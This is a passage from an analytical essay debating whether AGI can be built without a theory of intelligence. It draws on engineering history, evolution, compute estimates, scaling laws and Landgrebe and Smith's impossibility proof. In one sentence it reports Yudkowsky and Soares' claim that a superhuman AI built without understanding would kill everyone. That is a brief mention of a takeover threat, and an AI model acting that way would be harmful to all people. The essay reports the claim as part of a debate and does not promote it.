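His point about efficiency is strong, but it doesn't show that a theory would produce general intelligence sooner. Pei Wang's NARS and the cognitive architectures have had explicit theories for decades and remain far from the human range of abilities. Voss also calls the current approach a dead end, because he thinks no such addition can overcome the core limitations of language models. He offers no proof of this in his essay, but a few other writers claim to have one.

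### Turing, Braitenberg and Feynman

Alan Turing expected the opposite of what premise 1 implies. In the paper that introduced the Turing test, he wanted his definition of a machine to include a working machine whose engineers cannot satisfactorily describe how it operates because their method was largely experimental (Turing, 1950).

Later in the paper, Turing explained why they might work that way. He guessed that a program able to pass his test would need about a billion binary digits, and he could write about a thousand a day. Sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would produce about 1.1 billion digits (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50), provided they never threw anything away. Turing wanted a faster method, so he proposed writing a simple program comparable to a child's mind and then educating it. The experimenter would try one such program, see how well it learned, and then try another.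 He expected that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside the pupil, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

Developers today are in a similar position to the teacher Turing described. They understand the learning procedure they wrote much better than what it has produced. Turing had no working example and admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his view, so his paper is evidence only that the idea is old and coherent.

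The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg drew a related conclusion from imaginary toy vehicles in a 1984 book. One design has a light sensor and a motor on each side. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, a lamp on the left makes the left wheel turn faster, and the vehicle swerves to the right. If the wires cross, it turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it approaches. Someone who had only watched the two versions might call the first timid and the second aggressive, and might guess that the mechanism was much more complicated than two wires.

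In his book *Vehicles*, Braitenberg named the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. According to *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a programmer's page about simulating the book's vehicles, the law means that it is much harder to guess an internal structure from behaviour than to create a structure that produces the behaviour. Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015) quotes his related remark that people tend to overestimate a mechanism's complexity when they analyse it.

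If the law holds for intelligence, engineers could build an intelligent machine before neuroscientists explain the brain. But Braitenberg knew where every wire in his vehicles went. The law suggests that people can build something without first analysing a natural example of it, but it leaves open whether they can do so without understanding their own design. Turing's learning machine better illustrates that second possibility.

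The line "What I cannot create, I do not understand", which the physicist Richard Feynman left on his blackboard when he died in 1988, does not support premise 1, although people often cite it for that purpose. It is equivalent to "If I understand something, I can create it", and premise 1 is the converse, "If I can create something, I understand it". Medieval bakers are a counterexample to premise 1 but not to Feynman's line, because they made bread without understanding it. In any case, Feynman probably meant that he did not trust his grasp of a result until he could derive it himself.

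### Steam engines, aeroplanes and vaccines

Goertzel and Monroe write in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that people have often built things that worked well long before anyone understood the underlying principles. They think a fuller understanding of intelligence would help people build AGI, but that it is unclear how much understanding is needed. They give no examples, and the well-known ones differ in how much the inventors understood.

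In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger, installed a steam engine near Dudley in England to pump water out of a coal mine. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and the pressure of the outside air pushed the piston down. Seventeenth-century experimenters had already shown that air exerts pressure and that condensing steam leaves a partial vacuum. Historians disagree about how much of this Newcomen knew. Nobody at the time knew that heat is a form of energy, or how much work a given amount of it could do.

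The theory came from the French engineer Sadi Carnot in 1824, more than a century later. In its modern form, it says that an engine can turn at most this fraction of its heat into work:

1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

where one measures both temperatures from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C (373 kelvins) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 kelvins), the limit is 1 − 303/373, or about 19%. Newcomen's engines managed less than 1%. With steam at 180 °C the limit rises to 33%. Engineers had already begun to use hotter, high-pressure steam by then, but Carnot's theory explained why it helped and how much room was left for improvement. Rudolf Diesel started from that theory when he designed his engine in the 1890s.

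Orville and Wilbur Wright, who first flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903, knew more about their problem than Newcomen did about his. George Cayley had separated the problems of lift, propulsion and control a century earlier, and Otto Lilienthal had published tables of the lift he measured on curved wings. The tables seemed wrong, because the brothers' 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated. So they built a small wind tunnel and tested up to two hundred model wings. They also found that a standard constant in the lift formula, which engineers had long taken to be 0.005, should be about 0.0033, which alone reduced the predicted lift by a third.

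The Wright brothers lacked a theory of why a wing produces lift. Between 1902 and 1906, Martin Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Joukowsky in Russia worked out how lift depends on the circulation of air around a wing, but the brothers did not use their work. By about 1918, Ludwig Prandtl and his colleagues could calculate the lift and much of the drag of a complete wing from its shape, so designers no longer had to test every candidate wing.

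Yudkowsky's comparison with flight therefore only partly supports his argument. The Wrights needed a concept of lift, which freed them from copying a bird's flapping wings. But they treated lift as a force they could measure and tabulate, and they built the aeroplane without knowing what caused lift.

Edward Jenner knew the least about why his method worked. In 1796 he took matter from a cowpox sore on a milkmaid's hand and scratched it into the arm of an eight-year-old boy. Weeks later he exposed the boy to smallpox, and the boy did not fall ill. Jenner knew that people rarely caught smallpox twice and that country people believed cowpox protected them from it. He knew nothing of viruses or the immune system. He also thought that one vaccination protected people for life, but doctors later found that the protection wears off. Germ theory, which Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch established in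 the second half of the nineteenth century, eventually explained what Jenner had been passing from person to person.

Vaccination is a weaker parallel for an engineer who wants to build a complex machine from parts, because Jenner did not make very much. The virus and the boy's immune system already existed, and he only brought them together. But the developers of language models also start with something they did not make, the accumulated writing of millions of intelligent people.

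None of these inventors had a full theory of the mechanism, so premise 1 is false if understanding means having one. A weaker premise, that inventors need some relevant knowledge, is consistent with these cases, since Newcomen knew something about air pressure, the Wrights knew something about lift, and Jenner started from a reliable observation. But the weaker premise doesn't help the critics much, because AI developers also know a good deal about statistics, optimisation and how their models improve with size.

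### Slow progress and alchemy

In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), the economic historian Joel Mokyr uses the term "epistemic base" for what people know about the natural regularities behind a technique. When the base is narrowest, they know only that the technique works. As it widens, they also learn why it works and can predict what will happen if they change something.

Mokyr grants that people can invent things with little understanding of why they work, and that they did so for most of history. But he claims that such inventions are hard to improve or adapt, so progress tends to slow and stop. Without theory, inventors also waste effort on things that cannot work, such as perpetual motion machines. Vaccination fits this pattern well. After Jenner's smallpox vaccine, about eighty years passed before anyone produced a vaccine against another disease. Then Pasteur, who had a theory of germs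 and a way to weaken them in the laboratory, produced vaccines for chicken cholera, anthrax and rabies within about six years.

Critics of the AI companies can therefore argue, more defensibly, that progress without a theory of intelligence will probably be slow and will stall at some point nobody can predict. Unlike the original argument, this one is compatible with the companies succeeding anyway.

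A stall is less likely in AI than in eighteenth-century medicine, partly because researchers can run thousands of small experiments on a computer in the time it took Jenner to find a suitable patient, and fast trials can partly make up for missing theory. Scaling laws also help. These are fitted formulas that predict a model's average prediction error from its size and the amount of training data. Builders can use them, like Lilienthal's tables, to predict results without knowing why the formulas work. But trials of the largest models are slow and extremely expensive, so the lack of theory matters more there.

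AI researchers argued about this in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi of Google said in an award speech at NIPS, the field's leading conference, that machine learning had become alchemy. He said that alchemists had contributed to metallurgy, glass-making and medicine, but had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought alchemy was fine for a photo-sharing app, but wanted more rigorous knowledge behind systems that affect health care or political debate.

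One of his examples was batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the numbers passing between the layers of a neural network. It speeds up training, and its inventors said this was because it kept the distribution of those numbers stable. In 2018 researchers at MIT tested this explanation by adding noise that made the distributions unstable again. The networks still trained quickly, so the accepted explanation was apparently wrong.

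Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, published a reply the day after the speech. He called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong, and said that engineering has almost always come before theory. His examples included the steam engine, the aeroplane and the telescope, which preceded optical theory. He also recalled that most researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, partly because nobody could prove that they should work well, even though they did.

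LeCun's history is slightly oversimplified, since the Wrights relied on earlier measurements and on Cayley's analysis. But his warning about neural networks is important, because the demand for theory delayed a method that turned out to work. Rahimi was asking for reliability and never claimed that builders must fail without a theory, so neither man accepted premise 1. LeCun's later doubts about language models do not depend on that premise. He thinks that training on text is the wrong method, and he could think so even if he expected another method to work without a theory.

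### Whether builders of AGI have a comparable test

Defenders of the understanding argument can reply that these inventors always knew whether they had succeeded. Newcomen could see whether his engine emptied the mine, and later mine owners compared engines by their "duty", the weight of water that a bushel of coal could raise by one foot. The Wrights could time a flight, and Jenner could see whether the boy fell ill. Defenders can argue that without an agreed test for AGI, its builders would not know which attempts to keep.

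The comparison is fair, and generality makes the difficulty worse. An engine that pumps water one day will very probably pump it the next, but a model may pass a hundred tests using methods that work only on those tests, and then fail another. Roitblat compares a correct answer to an empty cookie jar, because you can't tell from the answer how the model reached it, just as you can't tell from the jar who took the cookies.

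People could still build a general intelligence without a final test, although they could not agree that they had succeeded. Training does not use a test of generality, and a general ability could develop because it helps a model predict text and solve tasks whose answers can be checked.

Trial and error depends on partial success being visible along the way. A wing with slightly more lift gives a slightly longer glide, so the Wrights could improve their design step by step. But a piece of uranium that is slightly too small to sustain a chain reaction doesn't give a slightly smaller explosion. Nobody would have arrived at a working atomic bomb by tinkering, so physicists had to calculate first. Something like premise 1 is therefore true of some technologies, and we can't tell in advance from the history of engineering whether AGI is one of them.

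Prediction loss falls gradually as models grow, which makes AI look more like flight than like the bomb. But gradual improvement can still fail to reach the goal, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks uses flight to argue this in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*. He compares AI research from 1956 onwards to flying in balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning, which he says will transform the world, to the powered aeroplane. But he places human-level intelligence on the Moon, and says that getting there will take rockets, which work on different principles, because no improvement to aeroplanes will be enough.

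Rockets also suit the understanding argument better than aeroplanes do. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation that relates a rocket's final speed to its fuel in 1903, more than half a century before the first satellite. By this equation, a rocket that has an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second and needs about 9.4 kilometres a second to reach orbit must weigh some 23 times as much at launch as when its fuel runs out. That is why engineers build rockets in stages that drop away, and it would have been very expensive to learn by trial and error.

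Brooks adds that we do not know how hard our version of the problem is. If the Earth had twice its diameter and the same density, its surface gravity would be twice as strong, and chemical rockets probably could not reach orbit. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have said whether such rockets would get people to the Moon.

He acknowledges that he already held his view and then found an analogy that worked. The analogy explains how decades of real progress could still fall short of general intelligence, but it gives no independent reason to believe that they will. An aeroplane can fly only so high because its wings and propellers need air. To make the same case about AI, a critic would have to identify something that the current method needs and will run out of. One candidate is human ability, if a system that learns by imitating people cannot do anything that people have not already done.

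## Evolution and gradient descent as ways of making what nobody designed

Evolution produced the human mind without a theory of minds. Animals with some genes left more descendants than animals with others, and after roughly a billion years of nervous systems, this process had led to people who can do physics. So general intelligence can arise without anyone first having a theory of it.

Evolution had no purpose, but people can choose a goal and use selection to reach it. Over thousands of years, farmers in Mexico turned teosinte, a wild grass with a handful of hard kernels on each ear, into maize by sowing seed from the plants they liked best. They did this without knowing anything about genes. If a company could search for intelligence as successfully as those farmers bred maize, premise 1 of the understanding argument would be false for intelligence too.

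Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the evolutionary argument in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, an answer on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that natural selection produced intelligence without understanding it, and that AI's recent successes came from gradient descent, which people can also use without understanding intelligence. They allow that understanding might help. They intend this as a warning, since they argue in the book that a superhuman machine made this way would kill everyone.

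In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, Yudkowsky and Soares also use evolution to argue that a theory of intelligence is possible. Bees can build hives but not dams, whereas humans, whose brains evolved when people were chipping handaxes, went on to design nuclear reactors. Evolution cannot have given humans a separate ability for designing reactors, so Yudkowsky and Soares infer that the genes exploited some underlying regularity, which science should be able to describe. This is fair evidence against Robin Hanson's suggestion that intelligence may be a mass of details. But the regularity could lie in how brains learn, and what an adult has learned could still be a mass of details.

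### How lucky evolution was

The philosopher David Chalmers and others have argued that if evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers probably can too, and before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, object that evolution may have been lucky. Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, through a smooth path of small improvements from the first nervous systems to human brains, or it might evolve on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either case, people would find themselves on a planet where it had evolved, so their own existence can't show them how likely that was.

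Even if the odds of human intelligence evolving were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the fact that it evolved shows that intelligence can arise without a theory. But with odds that low, people might not have the resources for a search that succeeds.

Philosophers disagree about whether our own existence is evidence about the odds, and Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. On one view, you should reason as if you were a random sample from everyone who exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% of people are after tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. On the other view, your existence had already made tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people,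 and the two factors cancel out.

Applied to planets, the first view makes the mere fact that intelligence evolved on Earth uninformative about how easily it evolves. The second view favours easy evolution so strongly that hardly any biological evidence could outweigh it. Shulman and Bostrom expect some readers to find this objectionable, so they also look for evidence that would be informative under the first view.

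Abilities that evolved more than once provide some evidence about how much luck it took to evolve intelligence. Every step needed to produce humans must have happened among our ancestors, or we would not be here, but our existence did not require any of those steps to happen again in other lineages. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows also developed tool use separately from us, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. So it probably took no extraordinary luck to get from simple nerves to a fairly clever animal. Luck may still have played a part in the origin of nerves, which happened only once, or in the last stretch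 from clever animals to people.

The timing of evolution also suggests how much luck it took to produce intelligence. Suppose someone has an hour to pick several locks by chance, and some of them would take far longer than an hour on average. Among the rare people who succeed, the hard locks all take about equally long, and the time left at the end is about as long as the time spent on one hard lock. The Earth will probably stay habitable for about another billion years, out of five or six billion in all, so evolution cannot have needed very many steps that depended on great luck. With seven such steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as ours. By the same reasoning, at most one such step could have happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

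If this is right, any great luck that evolution needed came mostly long ago, perhaps with the first cells, and an AI company does not have to repeat those steps. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument without crippling it. That seems fair, though the timing argument depends on a simple model in which each hard step has a constant chance of happening.

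### The cost of repeating evolution

Even if evolution was not especially lucky, its search may have been too large for anyone to repeat. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it might take to train an AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. One of her six estimates, the evolution anchor, adds up what all nervous systems have ever computed. It counts in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out the calculation:

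- about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons
- about 10²¹ animals alive at any one time
- about 10⁴ FLOP per second for the average animal, which is roughly a nematode worm

The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020. A training run ten thousand times as large would still fall short of 10⁴¹ by a factor of about thirty trillion.

Cotra treated the evolution anchor as a soft upper limit and gave it a weight of only 10%. Her lowest estimate, about 10²⁸ FLOP, started from what one brain computes between birth and the age of 32. Shulman and Bostrom had already made a calculation like the evolution anchor. They estimated that a computer would need 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second to repeat a billion years of neural activity in one year, although multiplying their lowest inputs gives 10³⁴. At the pace of progress they assumed, even a century of improvements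 in chips would not provide enough computing power.

Critics have since tried to correct the figure of 10⁴¹. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that it leaves out the animals' environment, which a programmer would also have to simulate. A commenter replied that a huge number of fairly simple games might work instead of a simulated environment. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that the limit may be vastly too low. One proposal collected by Ahuja and Schmidt raises it to as much as 10⁴⁷ to allow for evolution's luck, and another reaches 10⁶⁰ by simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. Their own best guess for an upper limit, based on the energy the Earth receives from the Sun, is about 2 × 10⁴⁰.

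A range of twenty orders of magnitude is too wide to be much use for planning. An engineer could also make large savings, because much of natural selection acted on immune systems and other things that an engineer could skip. Shulman and Bostrom said these savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knew.

Forecasters have since moved on from biological anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, credits Cotra with predicting the AI boom but says that her central date for AGI, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander as saying that one big error was to assume that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow by a factor of 3.7 at the assumed rate and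 243 at the true one. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo kept much of Cotra's model, but *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* says that his main improvement was to throw out the biological anchors.

The amount of computation required is a good objection to rerunning evolution, but AI companies have a kind of search that needs much less. Natural selection tries random changes and gets very little information from each trial, since all that counts is how many offspring the animal leaves. Backpropagation calculates which way to move each of a model's parameters, using about three times the computation of running the model once. In a model with 10 billion parameters, a random nudge typically changes the loss only about a hundred-thousandth as much as a nudge of the same size in the direction that backpropagation gives, and half the time it increases the loss. AI companies also train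 their models on an enormous body of human writing, which our ancestors did not have.

### Whether people will write the learning algorithm themselves

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks the comparison with evolution is misleading for another reason. His *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) starts from a program that learns to play Pac-Man. An outer algorithm, gradient descent, edits an inner algorithm that plays the game, much as natural selection edited the brain. People who apply this comparison fully to AGI expect the inner algorithm to be the AGI, and the outer one to do most of the design work and then be unnecessary once the AGI is running. Byrnes doubts that all three expectations will hold at once.

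He prefers to compare the human genome to the source code that engineers write, childhood to training, and the adult to the trained model. In this comparison, evolution corresponds to the engineers.

In his view, automated search is best for finding algorithms that need little computation but are too complicated to write by hand. A program that recognises trucks, for example, runs in a fraction of a second but has to cope with many details of shape and colour. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks but rest on a few simple principles, such as that things are often made of other things. If testing each candidate meant raising an artificial child for three months, ten years would allow only forty tests in a row. Programmers would surely study each result rather than wait for a blind search to finish.

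He adds that a solution found by blind search is likely to run slowly. If the search can only adjust a neural network, and the solution needs a memory, the search may build one out of matrix multiplications, even though the chip already has far faster memory.

Byrnes acknowledges a possible exception, which he calls probably the weakest point in this part of his argument. Training might produce an inner algorithm that already contains a great deal of knowledge and can keep adding to it indefinitely by itself. GPT-3 had part of this ability, since it could work some things out from its input. But he did not expect training to produce the rest, because a model can pass a quiz on a biology textbook either by learning from the textbook or by using biology it has already stored, and the more it has stored, the less learning improves its results.

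His doubt has held up fairly well, since Demis Hassabis still counts continual learning among the missing pieces. He also wrote that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm, and that he knew of no attempt to search for one from scratch that had led to the best results. That claim has held up less well. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind published a reinforcement-learning rule found by automated search, and reported that it beat the best hand-made rules on a standard set of Atari games. People had still designed the framework for the search.

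If Byrnes is right, the builders of AGI will understand their learning algorithm, which gives the critics part of what they want. A critic could say that this algorithm, which is still missing, is the theory of general intelligence. But Byrnes expects engineers to find it the usual way, with some theory and a lot of trial and error. He also thinks that learning algorithms are simple, and that GPT-3 is great evidence that an algorithm people can read and follow can acquire common-sense knowledge of the world. An engineer who wrote such an algorithm would be like Turing's teacher, who knows little of what goes on inside the pupil.

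### What engineers choose and what training finds

Training a language model takes over only part of the designer's job. Engineers still make at least four kinds of choice.

| Choice | A typical example | What it assumes about intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Predict the next token | Almost nothing |
| Architecture | A transformer, a network in which each position can draw on every earlier one | Useful information may lie far back in the text |
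| Data | Websites, books and computer code | Human writing shows the results of thought |
| Reward | A point if the program passes its tests | Practice on checkable tasks is worth having |

Training supplies the rest, including the values of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. It also produces mechanisms that engineers discover only afterwards. In 2022 researchers at the AI company Anthropic described one that they call an induction head. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Okafor" and, a page later, the word "Mrs" appears again. An induction head finds the token that followed the earlier "Mrs" and makes it more probable as the next token. This works even if the name never occurred in the training text. The researchers found induction heads in transformers of many sizes, and saw them form during a short period early in training, when the models also became much better at using what had come earlier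 in a document. The people who designed the transformer in 2017 wanted a translation system that would train quickly, and did not build this mechanism into it.

The part that people write can be very short. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a teaching program called nanoGPT that defines a model like GPT-2 in about 300 lines and trains it in about 300 more. Those lines rely on large software libraries for the arithmetic.

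So the four choices contain a little understanding of intelligence. The architecture reflects a few sensible ideas about language, and the reward draws on knowledge of particular fields such as mathematics. The data contribute by far the most, but people can choose good data without knowing how the system will learn from them, just as a librarian can choose good books for a child without knowing how the child's brain will learn from them. These choices are part of what Roitblat calls "anthropogenic debt", and a critic can reasonably ask how far a system could get without them.

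### The case for search

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks AI researchers have usually put too much of their own understanding into their systems. In his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), he says the biggest lesson of seventy years of AI research is that general methods that use more computation work best in the end, by a large margin. The two methods he has in mind are search and learning.

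Sutton's first example is chess. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program in a human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and of the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, networks that learn from examples replaced hand-made detectors of edges and shapes. Each time, built-in knowledge helped at first but later held progress back, while computers kept getting cheaper. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should build in only methods that can discover this complexity.

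Rodney Brooks replied within a week that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. Image-recognition networks succeeded partly because people had designed them to treat a cat in the left corner of a picture like a cat in the right corner. Brooks has a point, which also supports Byrnes, but a rule about position is much less than a theory of vision.

The essay is often cited in favour of large language models, though Sutton has doubts about them. In a 2025 interview he said that they use huge amounts of computation but also rely on a great deal of human knowledge, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He may be right, and those systems would need even less understanding from their builders.

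The boldest case for search is the scaling hypothesis, which Gwern Branwen defended in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), shortly after GPT-3 appeared. Its strong form holds that once engineers have an architecture that works at any size, they can simply train ever larger networks on varied data, and increasingly sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on that data. His main evidence was that GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which OpenAI had not designed it to do and the smaller GPT-2 could hardly do.

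To explain why predicting text might lead to general intelligence, Branwen follows a model's loss as it learns to predict English one character at a time. When the model guesses at random, its loss is 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter and space occurs lowers this to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, its sentences begin to make sense. People's loss on the same task is about 0.7 bits, and Branwen thinks most of what we call intelligence lies in the last small part of the gap between the model and people.

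In his sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that cannot connect the name with the pronoun has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds 1 bit to its loss. The sentence has 73 characters, so the mistake adds only about 0.014 bits per character. Confusion about who is alive in a long story would add far less. Once a model has learned everything easier, only these rare mistakes remain, and it has to correct them to reduce its loss further.

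A large model could in principle memorise answers instead of learning a method, but a table of every sum of two seven-digit numbers would have about 10¹⁴ entries. The method of adding digits and carrying is short and works for all of them. Branwen expects training on enough varied text to favour the method over the table.

He admits that this argument did not convince him before GPT-3. It reminded him of AIXI, which also solves everything in theory. Reaching a low enough loss might have taken more text than exists, or models might have kept learning trivia indefinitely. As far as he knew, nobody had predicted in numbers what GPT-3 would be able to do, and nobody could say what a larger model would learn. The scaling hypothesis is therefore a bet based on a trend, and its supporters have no theory of why general intelligence should appear at any particular size.

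### What a scaling law predicts

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as models, data and computation grow. The curve for GPT-3 implies that a thousand times as much computation reduces the loss by about 28%. These formulas use natural logarithms, so the loss is in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. Branwen seems to have overlooked the difference in units when he wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73. The 3.3 is in bits and equals about 2.3 nats, so the loss fell by about a quarter.

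The best-known scaling law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models in order to decide how large their next one should be. They published it in 2022 with the resulting model, Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because writers could have chosen other words. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The team's fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

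Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens:

- limited model: 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 = 406.4 / 4,868 = 0.083
- limited data: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 410.7 / 2,517 = 0.163
- L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 nats

That is about 2.8 bits, the same uncertainty as a choice between seven equally likely tokens.

DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had four times as many parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, and took about as much computation to train. The formula gives it a loss of 1.99. So a builder could work out in advance that the smaller model, trained on more text, would predict better. It did, and it scored over 7 percentage points higher on a broad set of exam questions.

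But the published constants were wrong. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI recovered most of the data from a chart in the Chinchilla paper and found that the formula fitted them badly. One of the Chinchilla researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The new constants were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. For Chinchilla they give a loss of about 1.97, almost the same as before. But the part of the loss that more parameters and data could still remove falls from 0.25 to 0.16, so the correction matters a good deal for estimating how much further scaling can go.

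Even with the right constants, this is a theory of prediction error. Neither of its two inputs describes what a model has learned or how it reasons. Similar formulas fit models that predict images or video. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found a similar rule for aircraft factories, where each doubling of total output cut the labour needed per aircraft by about 20%. Managers could use Wright's rule to forecast costs, but it doesn't explain how an aeroplane flies.

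A builder also cannot infer particular abilities from the loss. With unlimited parameters and text, the formula gives a loss of exactly E, and no system could predict that text any better. But nobody can calculate from L, N and D whether such a system could also run a hospital or discover a new law of physics.

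## Two claimed proofs that AGI cannot be built this way

Scaling laws do not show whether larger models will ever become generally intelligent. Two groups of critics claim to have proved mathematically that they cannot. One argues that a builder would need a mathematical model of the brain, which nobody can have. The other argues that no practical method can learn to behave like a human from examples of human behaviour. If either proof were sound, it would outweigh the historical examples of steam engines and vaccines, because it would show that the companies' trial and error cannot succeed.

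### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They mean that nobody will ever build one, and they say the same of a machine with the general cognitive performance of a crow. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the core argument in a revised second edition. It runs as follows:

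1. AGI requires an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer such an intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.

If all five premises are true, AGI is impossible.

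Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" to mean more than having many parts. They list seven features of complex systems, which the philosopher Jonathan Simon explains in a review on Philosophie.ch. A garden pond can illustrate all seven.

| Feature | What it means | In a pond |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary change | Parts, and even kinds of parts, come and go | Newts arrive one spring and the duckweed dies out |
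| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of parts interact in different ways | Herons eat frogs, while algae live on light and dissolved nutrients |
| Force overlay | Several basic physical forces act together | Gravity pulls silt down while electrical forces drive the chemistry of every cell |
| Non-ergodicity | Averages over possible states do not predict one system's course | The average of a thousand ponds says little about what this one will do |
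| Drivenness | Energy from outside keeps the system from settling down | The sun shines on it every day |
| Context-dependence | The boundary with the surroundings keeps changing | Heavy rain spreads the pond over the lawn |
| Chaos | Tiny differences can grow into large ones | One extra pair of sticklebacks may decide which insects survive |

Chaos is the easiest of these features to quantify. Suppose any error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. An error of 0.1 °C today will be 3.2 °C in ten days, and the forecast will be worthless soon after. A thermometer ten times as accurate would extend the useful forecast by less than a week. Landgrebe and Smith think the brain is even harder to predict, because it has the other six features as well.

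Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. The computer scientist William Rapaport rejects the comparison in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), because a perpetual motion machine would contradict well-established laws of physics and he finds no comparable law or proof in their book. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean impossibility in the sense of Turing's 1936 result that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing proved this by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. According to Rapaport, Landgrebe and Smith show only that no mathematics known today can fully model a complex system, and they often word their claim this way themselves, with phrases such as "any known type of mathematical model".

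Landgrebe and Smith consider whether someone might discover new mathematics, but they answer that this would have to be a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought it impossible. Rapaport replies that people before Newton could have said the same about calculus, and that two great physicists can be wrong. He also points out that a complex systems textbook cited by Landgrebe and Smith calls such systems "algorithmic" and rejects the claim that they are incomprehensible.

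Rapaport is right about this, but his reply only weakens the conclusion from "never" to "not with the mathematics we have". Even that weaker conclusion would be a serious problem for AI companies if building AGI required a full model of the brain. The argument therefore depends on premises 2 and 3, which together imply that one cannot build a mind without first modelling one.

### Building without a model

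A person can make a pond without having a model of it. She digs a hole, rain fills it, and within a few years the pond has all seven features. Saba (2022), in a review of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, makes this objection about software. He finds much of the book convincing, including the claim that no known mathematics describes the mind. But he notes that programmers can write programs that change their own behaviour as they run. These programs run on ordinary computers, even though no general method can predict what all of them will do.

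A program doesn't even have to change itself to be hard to predict. Consider a program that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one, repeating this until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, it takes 10 steps, but from 27 it takes 111 and climbs as high as 9,232 on the way. A beginner can write this program in a few minutes, but no mathematician has proved that it stops for every starting number.

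Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the program is itself a piece of mathematics, so its author did have a model of it. The author did have a model of the rule, but premise 3 requires a model that predicts behaviour, and the author could write the rule down without being able to predict what it would lead to. The developers of language models are in the same position with their training procedure.

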